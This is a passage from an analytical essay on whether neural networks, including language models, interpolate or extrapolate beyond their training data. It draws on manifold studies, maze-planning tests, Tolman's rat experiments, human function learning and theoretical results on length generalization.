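François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, agrees that most inputs are outside the hull but thinks that the hull is the wrong test for extrapolation. His view relies on the manifold hypothesis, that natural data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A manifold is a surface that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are $256^{784}$ possible images, about $10^{1888}$. Chollet points out that handwritten digits take up only a tiny part of this space, in a textbook passage reprinted in Dejan's *Why Deep Learning Works*.

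According to Chollet, a network learns to unfold the manifold, so that neighbours along a curved surface become neighbours in a flat one. The network can then handle a new input by interpolating between nearby training examples. In the circle example, unfolding means replacing the two coordinates with the angle. The new point at 40° was outside the hull in the plane, but its angle is halfway between 30° and 50°. With handwritten digits, averaging the pixels of two images gives two faint digits on top of each other, whereas moving along the manifold gives another plausible digit.

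Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions can lie outside the convex hull of the inputs and still interpolate along the manifold. He adds that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold. Ruis likewise suspects that people in this debate often disagree because they have not defined their terms.

That is fair, but Chollet's version is harder to test. Anyone can compute whether a point is in the convex hull of a list of points. To test interpolation along a manifold, we first need to find the manifold and the coordinates the network uses on it. If we choose the coordinates after seeing the network succeed, we can count nearly any success as interpolation.

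### Looking for the low-dimensional space

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to find such coordinates. He trained simple image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the activity of the last layer before the output, which had 128 units. He then used this activity to train an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct the input from that layer's activity. The narrow layer had 2, 4, 8 or 16 units.

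Bonnasse-Gahot tested how many dimensions mattered by putting the rebuilt activity back into the original classifier, with its weights unchanged, and measuring its accuracy. With 8 dimensions, and sometimes with only 4, the classifier did as well as before. Better classifiers needed fewer dimensions. He had first checked that the method recovered the right number of dimensions on artificial data where that number was known.

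In 2, 4 and 8 dimensions, almost all the test images were inside the hull of the training images, and in 16 dimensions about half were. These figures are consistent with the table above, where between 21% and 52% of test images were inside the hull in 20 dimensions of a trained network. With tens of thousands of training images, a hull in 4 dimensions will enclose nearly everything, so the more interesting finding is that so few dimensions preserved the accuracy.

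Bonnasse-Gahot used the 16-dimensional case, where about half the test images lie inside the hull, to compare two predictors of whether the classifier was right: whether a test image was inside the hull, and its distance to the nearest training image. Distance was the better predictor. The classifier was likely to label an image correctly if it was close to a training image, even outside the hull, and more likely to mislabel an image that was far from all training images, even inside it. Being inside the hull had no consistent effect across networks and datasets. The main exceptions to the result for distance were the weakest classifiers, on CIFAR-10, when distance was measured in certain ways. He concludes that these networks interpolate in a sense closer to what Chollet calls local generalization, meaning that they do well near their training data and gradually worse further away.

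This is good evidence against using the hull to predict accuracy, and Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with Balestriero and colleagues on that point. It is weaker evidence that the networks merely interpolate. The last layer of a classifier has to sort images into ten classes and can discard all other information. If the network recognises a strange-looking 7, its last-layer activity will tend to resemble the activity for other 7s, because that activity produces the answer "7". Some of the link between distance and accuracy therefore results from measuring distance in the last layer.

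Suppose a model trained on 10×10 mazes finds the correct first move in a 20×20 maze. Just before the output, its activity only needs to distinguish four moves, so the activity for "right" may look much the same for both sizes. If we measured there, the model would count as interpolating, even though it may have worked out a route longer than any in its training data. Bonnasse-Gahot's test images also came from the same collections as his training images, so his experiments did not include significantly different problems.

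### Do tokens lie on a manifold?

The manifold hypothesis is most familiar from images, which can change smoothly as an object turns or the light fades, but words have no obvious equivalent of this smooth change. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the hypothesis on the token embeddings of the open models GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

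Their test counts the points within a small distance $r$ of a given point. On a smooth surface with $k$ dimensions and evenly spread points, this count grows like $r^k$. On a flat sheet, where $k = 2$, doubling the distance gives four times as many points. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance therefore gives a straight line with slope $k$. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, for example, the slope is about 53. If the slope changes abruptly within the range of distances where a smooth surface should give a straight line, either the surface is not a manifold there or it bends very sharply.

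| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

About one token in a thousand fails the test. A manifold has to be regular at every point, so a few clear failures are enough to reject the manifold hypothesis for the whole set. For the other tokens the result is inconclusive, because passing the test does not show that the surface is smooth there. The estimated dimension also varies widely within a model. For Mistral-7B at short distances, it is 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter, a spread that a single manifold could not produce.

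This result counts against the idea that language models interpolate along a smooth surface of tokens. Chollet's claim, however, concerns the surface that a network learns to unfold, and Robinson and colleagues tested only the fixed embeddings that enter the first layer. Later layers combine each token with its context, which can separate meanings that share an embedding, such as "monitor" as a screen and "monitor" as the act of watching.

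Robinson and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that context does not reliably repair the irregularities. They reason that if the set of single tokens is not a manifold, then the sequences of one length and the sequences one token longer cannot both form manifolds. They also give conditions under which irregularities survive into the output of a generic transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B meet these conditions with the team's estimates of dimension at both short and longer distances, while the other two models meet them only with the longer-distance estimates.

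The first step of this argument has a gap. It relies on a lemma that if the product of a manifold and another space is a manifold, the other space must be one too. The mathematician R. H. Bing found a counterexample in the 1950s, though it is very contorted and may have little to do with tokens. A more practical weakness is that the argument covers every possible sequence of tokens, including gibberish. The texts people write are a tiny fraction of these sequences and could lie near a smooth surface even if the full set doesn't. The argument also applies only to generic transformers, and training might produce an unusual one.

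The result therefore rules out the simplest form of the manifold account for language but leaves open the version about later layers. Anyone who claims that a language model solves a new maze by interpolating along a manifold would have to find that manifold in the model's activity and show that the new maze lies between the training mazes on it.

### Interpolation as zero training error

"Interpolation" has another meaning that gets confused with the convex-hull sense. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) calls a classifier "interpolated" if its squared error on the training data is zero or close to it, a definition that involves neither a hull nor new inputs. Yet this is the first work Kim and colleagues cite when they mention the convex-hull sense.

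The citation probably came from Balestriero and colleagues, who list it with the same two other papers, in the same order, as examples of work that relies on interpolating data. Shortly afterwards, they warn readers not to confuse their definition with the "interpolation regime", in which a model has zero training loss.

In this sense, a maze model interpolates its 50,000 training mazes if it gives the right route for all of them with complete certainty, regardless of how many 20×20 mazes it solves. The usage comes from curve fitting, where an interpolating curve passes through every data point.

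Belkin and colleagues wanted to know why models that fit their training data perfectly often do well on new data, when classical statistics would lead one to expect that they had fitted the noise. They studied kernel machines, which make predictions by adding up the similarities between a new input and each training example, with a learned weight for each:

$$f(x)=\alpha_1K(x_1,x)+\dots+\alpha_NK(x_N,x)$$

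Here $K$ measures similarity and the $\alpha_i$ are the weights. On six real datasets and two artificial ones, kernel machines with zero or almost zero training error did well on test data, even after the experimenters randomly relabelled many of the training examples. A model that fits its training data perfectly can therefore do well on new problems of the same kind, but a perfect fit does not guarantee this, because infinitely many functions pass through the same training points and differ elsewhere. Belkin and colleagues suggest that success on new data depends on which of these functions the training procedure tends to produce.

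## Why success on new problems might reveal internal structure

Many procedures can solve the same training mazes, just as many curves can pass through the same points. The procedures give different answers on other mazes, so extrapolation might be evidence of planning, or more exactly of internal structure. Internal structure here means a representation or procedure inside the network that mirrors the task's states and rules and that the network uses to produce its answers. A stored list of routes doesn't qualify, because nothing in it corresponds to the rules for moving.

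### Where the procedures disagree

In the small maze with walls at (1,1) and (2,2) and a pit at (3,0), a stored route, a planner and a simple shortcut all give the same answer. The shortcut is to step right if the goal is further right and the next square is safe, and otherwise to step up. It happens to work here because the pit forces the system to move up at the right square.

| Maze | Stored route | Shortcut | Planner |
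|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| Wall at (1,0) instead of (1,1) | Hits a wall at once | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| A single wall, at (2,1) | Hits the wall | Gets stuck at (2,0) | Reaches the goal |

Moving one wall distinguishes the lookup table from the planner, but not the shortcut, which finds the same new route as the planner. Distinguishing the shortcut requires a maze with a trap. With a single wall at (2,1), the shortcut leads to (2,0), where the pit is on the right and the wall is above. The planner can avoid this trap by going right, up, up, right, right.

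All three mazes are the same size, so a tester doesn't strictly need a larger grid. Larger grids help mainly because they have room for more traps. A shortcut that chooses correctly at 95% of junctions solves 81% of mazes with four junctions, which could be mistaken for competence, but only 36% of mazes with twenty.

Training favours any procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution, so a model could score well there by lookup, shortcuts or planning. On significantly different problems, a lookup table has no entry and shortcuts eventually lead into a trap. Planning still works because it relies only on the rules for moving, which haven't changed. A high score on such problems is therefore evidence that the model plans.

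Kim and colleagues propose that "extrapolability", the ability to handle new and complex environments after training on simple demonstrations, "can serve as a proxy" for a cognitive map. People adapt what they have learned to new environments, and cognitive scientists attribute this ability to cognitive maps. Language models do well on problems like their training problems but badly on others, so Kim and colleagues consider extrapolation the fundamental difference between people and language models.

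A proxy is something we can measure that usually accompanies something we can't. Researchers can only find out how closely the two go together by looking inside networks.

### How much one result should count

Bayes' rule shows what the proxy needs in order to work. If $S$ stands for "the model has internal structure for this task", then

$$P(S\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(\text{pass}\mid S)\,P(S)+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)}$$

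The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have the structure, so the prior probability is 0.2. On an extrapolation test, 70% of the models with the structure pass, and so do 5% of those without it. This means 140 models with the structure and 40 without it pass, so 78% of the models that pass have the structure. Of the 820 that fail, 60 (7%) have it.

| Test | Pass rate with structure | Pass rate without | Probability of structure after a pass | After a failure |
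|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Extrapolation | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Extrapolation, but very hard | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Extrapolation, but shortcuts often work | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Passing the interpolation test raises the probability only from 0.20 to 0.21, because nearly every model passes. Real interpolation scores can be similarly high. In *Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?* (Aghzal, Plaku and Yao, 2023), small fine-tuned models solved up to 98% of unseen grids of the training size but did poorly on other sizes.

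This calculation depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, so whether a test counts as extrapolation matters only insofar as it changes that ratio. An open 1000×1000 grid is far outside the training data of Kim and colleagues, but the right-then-up shortcut solves it perfectly, so success on it would be weak evidence of planning. Success on the 4×3 maze with a wall at (2,1) would be better evidence, at least against that shortcut.

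The pass rate without structure is also the hardest number to estimate, because it has to cover every procedure that isn't planning, including ones the tester hasn't thought of. A second test may not solve this problem. If the results were independent, two passes would raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.98, but a shortcut that works on one test may well work on the other for the same reason.

And the prior matters. Someone who began at 0.02 would reach only 0.22 after the same pass on the ordinary extrapolation test.

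### Passing without the structure, failing with it

Success on new problems is an imperfect proxy for internal structure. A model can pass without having the structure because a simpler procedure also works, as on an open grid, or because the problems aren't really new. The second possibility is a constant worry with released models, since outsiders can't check whether a "new" problem was in the training data.

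A model can also have the structure and still fail. It may be unable to keep track of a very long description, the wording of the test may be unfamiliar, or small errors may accumulate. Suppose a model plans perfectly but writes each move correctly only 97% of the time. It would get a five-move route completely right 86% of the time, but a 38-move route, the distance between opposite corners of an open 20×20 grid, only 31% of the time. The longer route is roughly the "very hard" test in the table, where a failure barely lowers the probability of structure, from 0.20 to 0.16.

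If a model passes, the tester should ask what else could have produced the pass, and if it fails, whether the same procedure would have succeeded with an easier format or a shorter answer. Scoring individual moves as well as whole routes helps, because a planner that slips occasionally still gets 97% of its moves right.

### Tolman's rats

Psychologists faced these problems in the 1940s. According to the dominant stimulus-response theories, a rat in a maze learns to make certain responses, such as running down the path it was trained on. Edward Tolman thought that the rat also comes to expect food in a particular place. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in the training maze, so that behaviour could not show which theory was right.

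Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, conceded that Tolman's earlier statements of his theory had made "expecting food at location L" equivalent to running down the practised path, which made the dispute only about words. They therefore redefined the phrase so that a rat expects food at a location if it takes the path pointing directly there when the practised path is blocked and other paths are open. Kim and colleagues also turn from familiar problems to new ones, but they treat success as a sign of a cognitive map, whereas Tolman and colleagues made the new behaviour part of what "expects" means. Because a definition can't turn out false, the empirical question became whether any rats behaved that way.

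The experimenters trained 56 rats to cross a round table, run through an alley, turn left, then right, then right again, and follow a long path to the food. After four days, each rat had made the whole trip five times. On the fifth day, the experimenters blocked the alley and fanned twelve six-foot paths out from the table at 10-degree intervals, with six shorter ones on the left, where space was limited. Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) chose the path that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen among the twelve long paths at random, about four would have taken that one. Only 9% took either of the two paths nearest to the practised route.

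This is good evidence that some of the rats weren't just repeating the nearest thing to a trained response. But most of the rats did not take the direct path. Tolman and colleagues thought they had trained the rats too little and expected that a few more days would have fixed this. They may be right, but they hadn't tested it.

There was also a lamp just behind the food box, the only light in the room, so a rat could have chosen the direct path simply by running towards the light. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light reached the rats at a different angle on the new path, and that if a similar view of the light were enough, the two adjacent paths should have been popular too, but only five rats took them. This is a good reply to the idea that the rats responded to a familiar-looking light, but it is less convincing against the simpler idea that they headed for the lamp, since the direct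 path led close to it.

### Simpler explanations of shortcuts

Andrew Bennett made the general version of this objection in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?* (1996). He argued that no published case of an animal taking a novel shortcut was clear evidence for a cognitive map, because nobody had ruled out simpler explanations. The shortcut might not be new to the animal. The animal might recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and go towards it. Or it might use path integration, keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction.

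According to the measurements that Tolman and colleagues give, a trained rat ran about 36 inches forward from the middle of the table, then 18 to the left, 18 forward and 60 to the right. That adds up to 54 inches forward and 42 to the right, a direction about 38 degrees to the right of the alley. The 19 rats chose the path at 40 degrees. A rat could therefore have picked it by path integration, which requires two running totals and no representation of the layout.

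A model can also do well on the grid maze without a map. If it only keeps track of "three more to the right, two more up", it will do well wherever few walls get in the way. These two running totals are a kind of structure, since they reflect how moves change position, but they are far from a map because they don't include the walls.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have mostly failed. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed a dozen replications with rats, squirrel monkeys and people. Only 17% of the experiments showed shortcutting. In 32% the subjects favoured paths next to the practised route, and in 26% they had no preference. The original result probably doesn't hold reliably for rats.

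There is better evidence from other species. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) discusses a project that tracked fruit bats from their first flight and found that they took novel shortcuts, both within their home ranges and from outside them. A complete record of a bat's flights shows whether a route is new to it, just as training a model from scratch on known data shows whether a problem is new to the model. The record doesn't by itself rule out the possibility that the bats navigated by landmarks.

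Dhein (2023) examined the long-running dispute over whether insects have maps and found that the rival research groups largely agree about what it would take for an insect to have one. If so, the harder problem is finding an experiment that only an animal with a map could pass, rather than agreeing on what "map" means.

### Learning a curve and extending it

Psychologists have also used extrapolation to test whether people learn rules or memorise examples. In function learning, people see pairs of quantities, such as the dose of a substance and its effect, and learn to predict one from the other. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) reported the most thorough study at the time of how people extend such a relationship beyond the examples. In the subtitle, they call extrapolation the "sine qua non", or essential condition, of abstraction.

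Their 108 students saw the dose as the length of a bar, on a scale from 0 to 100, and predicted the effect by filling in a second bar that ran from 0 to 250. The computer then showed the right answer. The 200 training trials used only doses between 30 and 70. One group learned the linear rule $y=2.2x+30$, another learned the quadratic rule $y=210-(x-50)^2/12$, and a third learned an exponential curve. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback: 15 for new doses inside the training range, 15 for doses below it and 15 for doses above it.

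Inside the range, the average error was 3.2 units on the 250-unit scale, hardly worse than the 2.4 at the end of training. Outside it, most students gave answers well beyond any they had seen, in roughly the right direction, but their errors were larger. They underestimated the straight line and overestimated both curves.

The quadratic condition is the most revealing because different procedures produce very different predictions there. Of the 36 students, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end and two at neither. The last two gave flat answers close to those they had learned at the edge of the training range, as a lookup table with a nearest-match rule would. These differences did not show in training or on the interpolation test, so a researcher with only those scores would have concluded that everyone had learned the same thing.

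This supports the proxy argument about as directly as human data can, because people with similar scores inside the range used different procedures, and only the extrapolation test revealed the difference. But the 29 who passed may not have learned the quadratic rule. The table compares their average answers at the lowest and highest test doses with the answers three simple procedures would give, calculated from the formula.

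| Who or what is predicting | Dose 1 | Dose 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the answer for the nearest training dose | 177 | 177 |
| Extend the curve's slope at the edge of the training range | 80 | 80 |
| The 29 students (average) | 63 | 81 |
| Apply the quadratic rule | 10 | 10 |

On average the students were much closer to a straight line than to the real curve. (Averages hide a lot here, and a few individuals followed the curve very well.) DeLosh and colleagues built a model, EXAM, that behaves this way. It stores the training examples and no overall rule. Given a new dose $x$, it finds the nearest stored dose $x_i$ and its neighbours on either side, and answers

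$$y=y_i+\frac{y_{i+1}-y_{i-1}}{x_{i+1}-x_{i-1}}\,(x-x_i)$$

At the edge of the training range, where one neighbour is missing, the nearest example takes its place. EXAM matched the students' errors better than two models that learn an explicit rule and one that learns only associations. The purely associative model could barely produce answers outside the range of its training answers, and one of the rule models was too accurate to match the students' errors.

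If the true rule is a straight line, EXAM can extrapolate perfectly without representing that line as a rule, so passing the linear test doesn't show that it learned the rule. The quadratic test shows that it hasn't, because its local continuation departs from the curve. To distinguish a learned rule from local continuation, a tester needs problems on which the two give very different answers.

The "sine qua non" claim is also easy to misread as support for the proxy. DeLosh and colleagues explain in a footnote that abstraction is commonly thought to be necessary for extrapolation, whereas they claim that extrapolation is necessary for abstraction. In EXAM, no abstraction takes place until a new problem requires extrapolation. The proxy argument depends on the common view, because it assumes that a model without the abstraction would fail. EXAM, which stores examples, is a partial counterexample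 to that assumption.

### Do people extrapolate easily?

Kim and colleagues write that people, unlike language models, solve long planning problems "effortlessly even in challenging environments". They base this claim about people on earlier studies, which provide less support for it than one would expect.

As evidence that people can adapt to new environments, they cite *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021). That paper is mainly about image classifiers, though it mentions reports that human vision and behaviour involve extrapolation. It uses "extrapolation" in the convex-hull sense, in which image classifiers extrapolate too, so it can't establish that extrapolation separates people from networks. They also cite an experiment on how mice navigate.

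They also cite research by Florian Kadner and colleagues that tracked people's eye movements in mazes. People's gaze followed the structure of the maze, as if they were walking through it in their heads, and they searched more deeply or more broadly depending on the maze. This is decent evidence that people plan in mazes by simulating moves. But it doesn't test extrapolation, which would require people who had only experienced small mazes. Adults have decades of practice navigating buildings and streets, so a 20×20 maze may not be significantly new to them.

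Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual version of Tolman's rat maze, with 18 routes in the test phase. Some groups had a light by the goal and another had only ambient light, but the study did not find shortcutting. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning* (2022) reports three more experiments with people in a virtual copy of the maze. Participants mostly followed the route they had learned or used the light as a beacon. Adding distant landmarks or richer cues from their own movement made no overall difference.

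People can fail a new-route test even though they have cognitive maps, or at least the ability to build them. These participants had learned a few corridors in an unfamiliar virtual building, and following the old route is a sensible choice for someone who isn't sure of the layout. A language model's failures on such a test might likewise not mean that it lacks an internal map.

In function learning, too, people can know more about a rule than their extrapolations show, as the title of *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning (2021)* states. Byun, in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people relied on their prior beliefs when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training function very well. Someone who expects a bigger dose always to have a bigger effect might predict a rise beyond the training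 range even though the curve they learned was falling.

People do extrapolate, often in the right direction, but with large and predictable errors that depend on the task. People may still extrapolate robustly on some tasks where language models don't, but we can't conclude this from these studies.

### Understanding and the training regime

Philosophers have drawn a similar link between extrapolation and understanding. Freeborn describes the dispute over whether networks interpolate or extrapolate as a "proxy battle" over whether they understand. Researchers find "understanding" too vague to test, so they argue about something measurable. He thinks the proxy is relevant, because understanding should involve grasping structure that extends beyond a good local fit to the training data, but insufficient on its own.

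On his account, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model's parts to the target's parts, and the system can use the model to derive predictions. For the maze, this would mean that something in the network corresponds to squares and walls, and that the network uses it to produce its answer. These conditions are close to "internal structure" as defined here. Extrapolation is not one of them, but one would expect a system that meets them to succeed outside its training regime.

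Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, which Freeborn illustrates with astronomy. Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions allowed reliable short-term prediction, which gave him a little understanding. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from ellipses, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force. Freeborn suspects that today's networks usually have what he calls fractured understanding, with competence spread over many locally reliable fragments and few general principles. A maze model might have one fragment that handles corridors and another that handles dead ends near the goal. The yes-or-no hypothesis $S$ in the Bayesian calculation is too coarse for such a model, which would pass some extrapolation tests and fail others. Averaging the results would hide what the model had learned.

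A more basic objection is that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is a poor way to classify tasks with many dimensions. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard relied on this kind of distinction in a podcast released in March 2026, discussed in the blog post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. He argued that the difference between being intelligent and pretending to be doesn't matter while the user stays in the region where the pretence works, but that models look stupid once the user leaves it.

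But the training data may not form a single region with a border, because almost every real request to a language model resembles the data in some respects and differs from it in others. When the model fails, it is hard to show which difference caused the failure. Language models' weakness at spatial reasoning, for instance, might come from failing to go beyond text, from having too few spatial examples in the text, or from an unsuitable architecture, and only some of these are failures to extrapolate.

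Even in a very simple case, whether a task counts as interpolation or extrapolation can depend on how we describe the inputs, as it did with convex hulls. Freeborn describes how Gary Marcus trained a small network to output whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. Marcus took this as a failure to extrapolate. On the number line, though, 3 lies between 2 and 4, so the network failed to interpolate. If we write the numbers in binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so the odd numbers fall outside the range of the training data.

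The objection is strong against sweeping claims such as "language models can't extrapolate". It is much weaker against a controlled experiment in which the researcher creates the training data, then changes one specific property and keeps the rest as constant as possible. The researcher then knows exactly what is new about the test problems, and can run a particular shortcut on them to estimate how well it would do.

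## What theory says about models outside their training data

Training data can't determine what a model does on inputs outside the range the training distribution covers. For any model trained on mazes with sides of up to 10 squares, there could be another that gives the same answers on those mazes but answers "up, up, up" on all larger ones. No number of training examples of the same sizes would distinguish the two models. Theories of extrapolation therefore start from an assumption about the models, the task or both.

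### How far models can disagree

Cen and colleagues turned this freedom into a number. They take a class $\mathcal P$ of language models, such as all the models that one network could become, and the set $\mathcal X$ of sequences observed in training (their narrow sense of the support). The extrapolation uncertainty at distance $\delta$ is

$$\mathcal U_{\mathcal P}(\delta)=\sup_{X':\,d(X',\mathcal X)\le\delta}\ \ \sup_{\substack{P,Q\in\mathcal P\\ P=Q\text{ on }\mathcal X}}\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid X'),\,Q(\cdot\mid X')\big)$$

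The uncertainty is the largest possible difference between the next-token predictions of two models in the class that make identical predictions after every training sequence. The difference is measured by total variation distance, on a new prompt at most $\delta$ away from the nearest training sequence. The distance between sequences could be the number of tokens that differ. If the class contains the original maze model and the "up, up, up" version, and the original is certain that an 11×11 maze starts with "right", the uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 once $\delta$ is large enough to include that maze.

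The uncertainty is zero at $\delta=0$, never falls as $\delta$ grows, and approaches a limit. Cen and colleagues call a class extrapolable if the uncertainty is zero at every distance $\delta$.

This uncertainty measures how much the models disagree, not how wrong they are. If the class contains the true model, that model is among those that fit the data, so the error of any model that fits is at most the uncertainty. If the class doesn't contain the true model, the models that fit could all agree and still be wrong. This can happen with a class of models that ignore their prompts, which is perfectly extrapolable.

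Cen and colleagues propose reducing the uncertainty by randomly changing the prompt before each prediction, in both training and use, for example by inserting synonyms. They prove that this preserves perfect extrapolability under a mild condition and multiplies the limiting uncertainty by at most $2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of altered texts from any two prompts. An improvement is guaranteed when $\alpha$ is below one half. For a procedure that replaces each of $\ell$ tokens with a random one with probability $\beta$, their bound on $\alpha$ is $(1-\beta)\ell$. With 20 tokens, the length of most prompts in their tests, this bound guarantees an improvement only if $\beta$ exceeds 97.5%, and the models then agree because hardly any of the prompt is left.

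Another of their theorems gives zero uncertainty if the procedure treats every new prompt exactly like some training prompt. That is reasonable when the new prompt only replaces "big" with "large". But a model that treated a 20×20 maze exactly like one of its 10×10 training mazes would give the same route for both.

In their experiments, which used milder changes, the method worked fairly well. They trained three small models on Wikipedia articles and scored the models' continuations of other texts from 0 to 1 by similarity to human writing. GPT-2's score rose from 0.47 to 0.57 on web pages and from 0.10 to 0.17 on stories. It also rose from 0.74 to 0.89 on unseen Wikipedia text, so the benefit isn't specific to extrapolation. In a simulation with artificial text, the method reduced errors in predicting what follows tokens that never occurred in training. But they had drawn each token's statistics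 independently, so the training data contained no information about the missing tokens, and the gain can only have come from a safer default guess.

### Continuing in a straight line

We can work out how some networks extrapolate. A ReLU unit computes $\max(0,wx+b)$, which is zero on one side of a switching point and a straight line on the other. The output of a network of such units with a single input $x$ is therefore made of connected straight segments, and beyond the last switching point it continues in a straight line.

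In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Keyulu Xu and colleagues (2021) proved that the outputs of very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach a straight line as inputs move away from the origin in any direction. In their experiments, this happened soon after the inputs left the training range.

Suppose a network has learned $x^2$ between −1 and 1. The slope at $x=1$ is 2, so a network that continues along the tangent gives $1+2\times(3-1)=5$ at $x=3$ instead of 9. At $x=10$ it gives 19 instead of 100. More training points between −1 and 1 would only make the slope more accurate. The students who learned a quadratic dose curve made a similar error.

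If the true function is a straight line, the same default is correct. Xu and colleagues proved that the network then extrapolates correctly, provided that the training data cover every direction. They also applied the idea to shortest paths, where the distance $d(u)$ from the start to a point $u$ satisfies

$$d(u)=\min_v\big(d(v)+w(v,u)\big)$$

with $v$ running over the neighbours of $u$, and $w(v,u)$ the length of the step between them. The sum is linear but the minimum isn't. Networks with the minimum built in, which only had to learn the linear part, extrapolated to larger graphs much better than networks that added up their neighbours' values. This supports the link between extrapolation and structure, although here the designers supplied much of the structure themselves.

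The theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models. Making a maze larger isn't the same as moving an input further along a line, and transformers use operations besides ReLU, including one that rescales the activations at each layer.

### Unseen combinations

Compositional extrapolation needs an assumption about how the parts interact. Suppose a patient's response is 1 with no drugs, 3 with drug B alone and 4 with drug A alone, so that $f(0,0)=1$, $f(0,1)=3$ and $f(1,0)=4$. If the effects add up, A contributes 3 and B contributes 2, and both together give $f(1,1)=1+3+2=6$. Without that assumption, every function of the form

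$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+3x_1+2x_2+c\,x_1x_2$$

fits the three observations and gives $6+c$ for the combination, where $c$ can be any number. If the effects multiply, for instance, the answer is $3\times4=12$.

The effects of walls on the length of a maze's shortest route are not additive. In an open grid with four columns and three rows, the shortest route from (0,0) to (3,2) takes five moves. A wall at either (1,0) or (0,1) alone doesn't change that. If the effects were additive, the route would still take five moves with both walls, but the agent can't leave the starting square.

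Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that interactions are sometimes recoverable from data in which only one input is active at a time. Their model is

$$Y=\sum_j f_j(X_j)+\sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^\top X+h_k(\varepsilon)\big)$$

The $f_j$ are separate effects, the $g_k$ are nonlinear functions that create interactions, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The method is possible because the noise is added before $g_k$ is applied. In the drug example, suppose $Y=\exp(x_1\log4+x_2\log3+\varepsilon)$, where the median of $\varepsilon$ is zero. The median responses are then 1, 3 and 4, as before, and 12 for the combination. A patient on drug A alone whose $\varepsilon$ happens to be $\log3$ also has a response of 12, so the single-drug data already include responses typical of the combination. The spread is also informative, because responses to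 drug A vary four times as much as those of untreated patients, whereas both groups would vary equally if the effects and the noise were added without a nonlinear function.

Under further assumptions, chiefly that the interaction part always rises or always falls with $\varepsilon$, Šola and colleagues prove that the single-input data determine the responses to all combinations of the observed values. The guarantee does not cover doses larger than those observed. It also relies on an assumption about noise in place of additivity. If responses to drug A vary more for some unrelated reason, the prediction of 12 has no basis. Their software doesn't enforce all the assumptions, and they note that it is hard to tell from single-input data whether the number of interaction terms matters.

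### Programs that work at every length

For extrapolation to longer inputs, the useful assumption is that a single short program solves the task at every length. Gail Weiss and colleagues designed the programming language RASP in 2021 so that its operations match those of a transformer. In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers extrapolate to longer inputs on tasks that a short program in a variant of RASP can solve.

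Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, work with C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can count the tokens so far that meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare the result with a fixed number. One of their example programs recognises brackets nested at most four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0.

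A similar program can check routes through the small maze. After any number of moves, the agent's first coordinate is the number of rights minus the number of lefts, and its second is the number of ups minus the number of downs. The program checks that the agent stays on the grid, avoids (1,1), (2,2) and (3,0), and ends at (3,2). It works equally well on a route of five moves and on one that wanders back and forth for five thousand.

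No C-RASP program can decide whether a text contains an even number of a's, a task called PARITY, and transformers trained on this task have repeatedly failed on longer texts. Xinting Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that, under an idealised training procedure, a transformer extrapolates to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program, which is the positive half of the conjecture. Their theorem guarantees this only once the training texts are long enough, and it does not specify that length.

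### How long the training examples have to be

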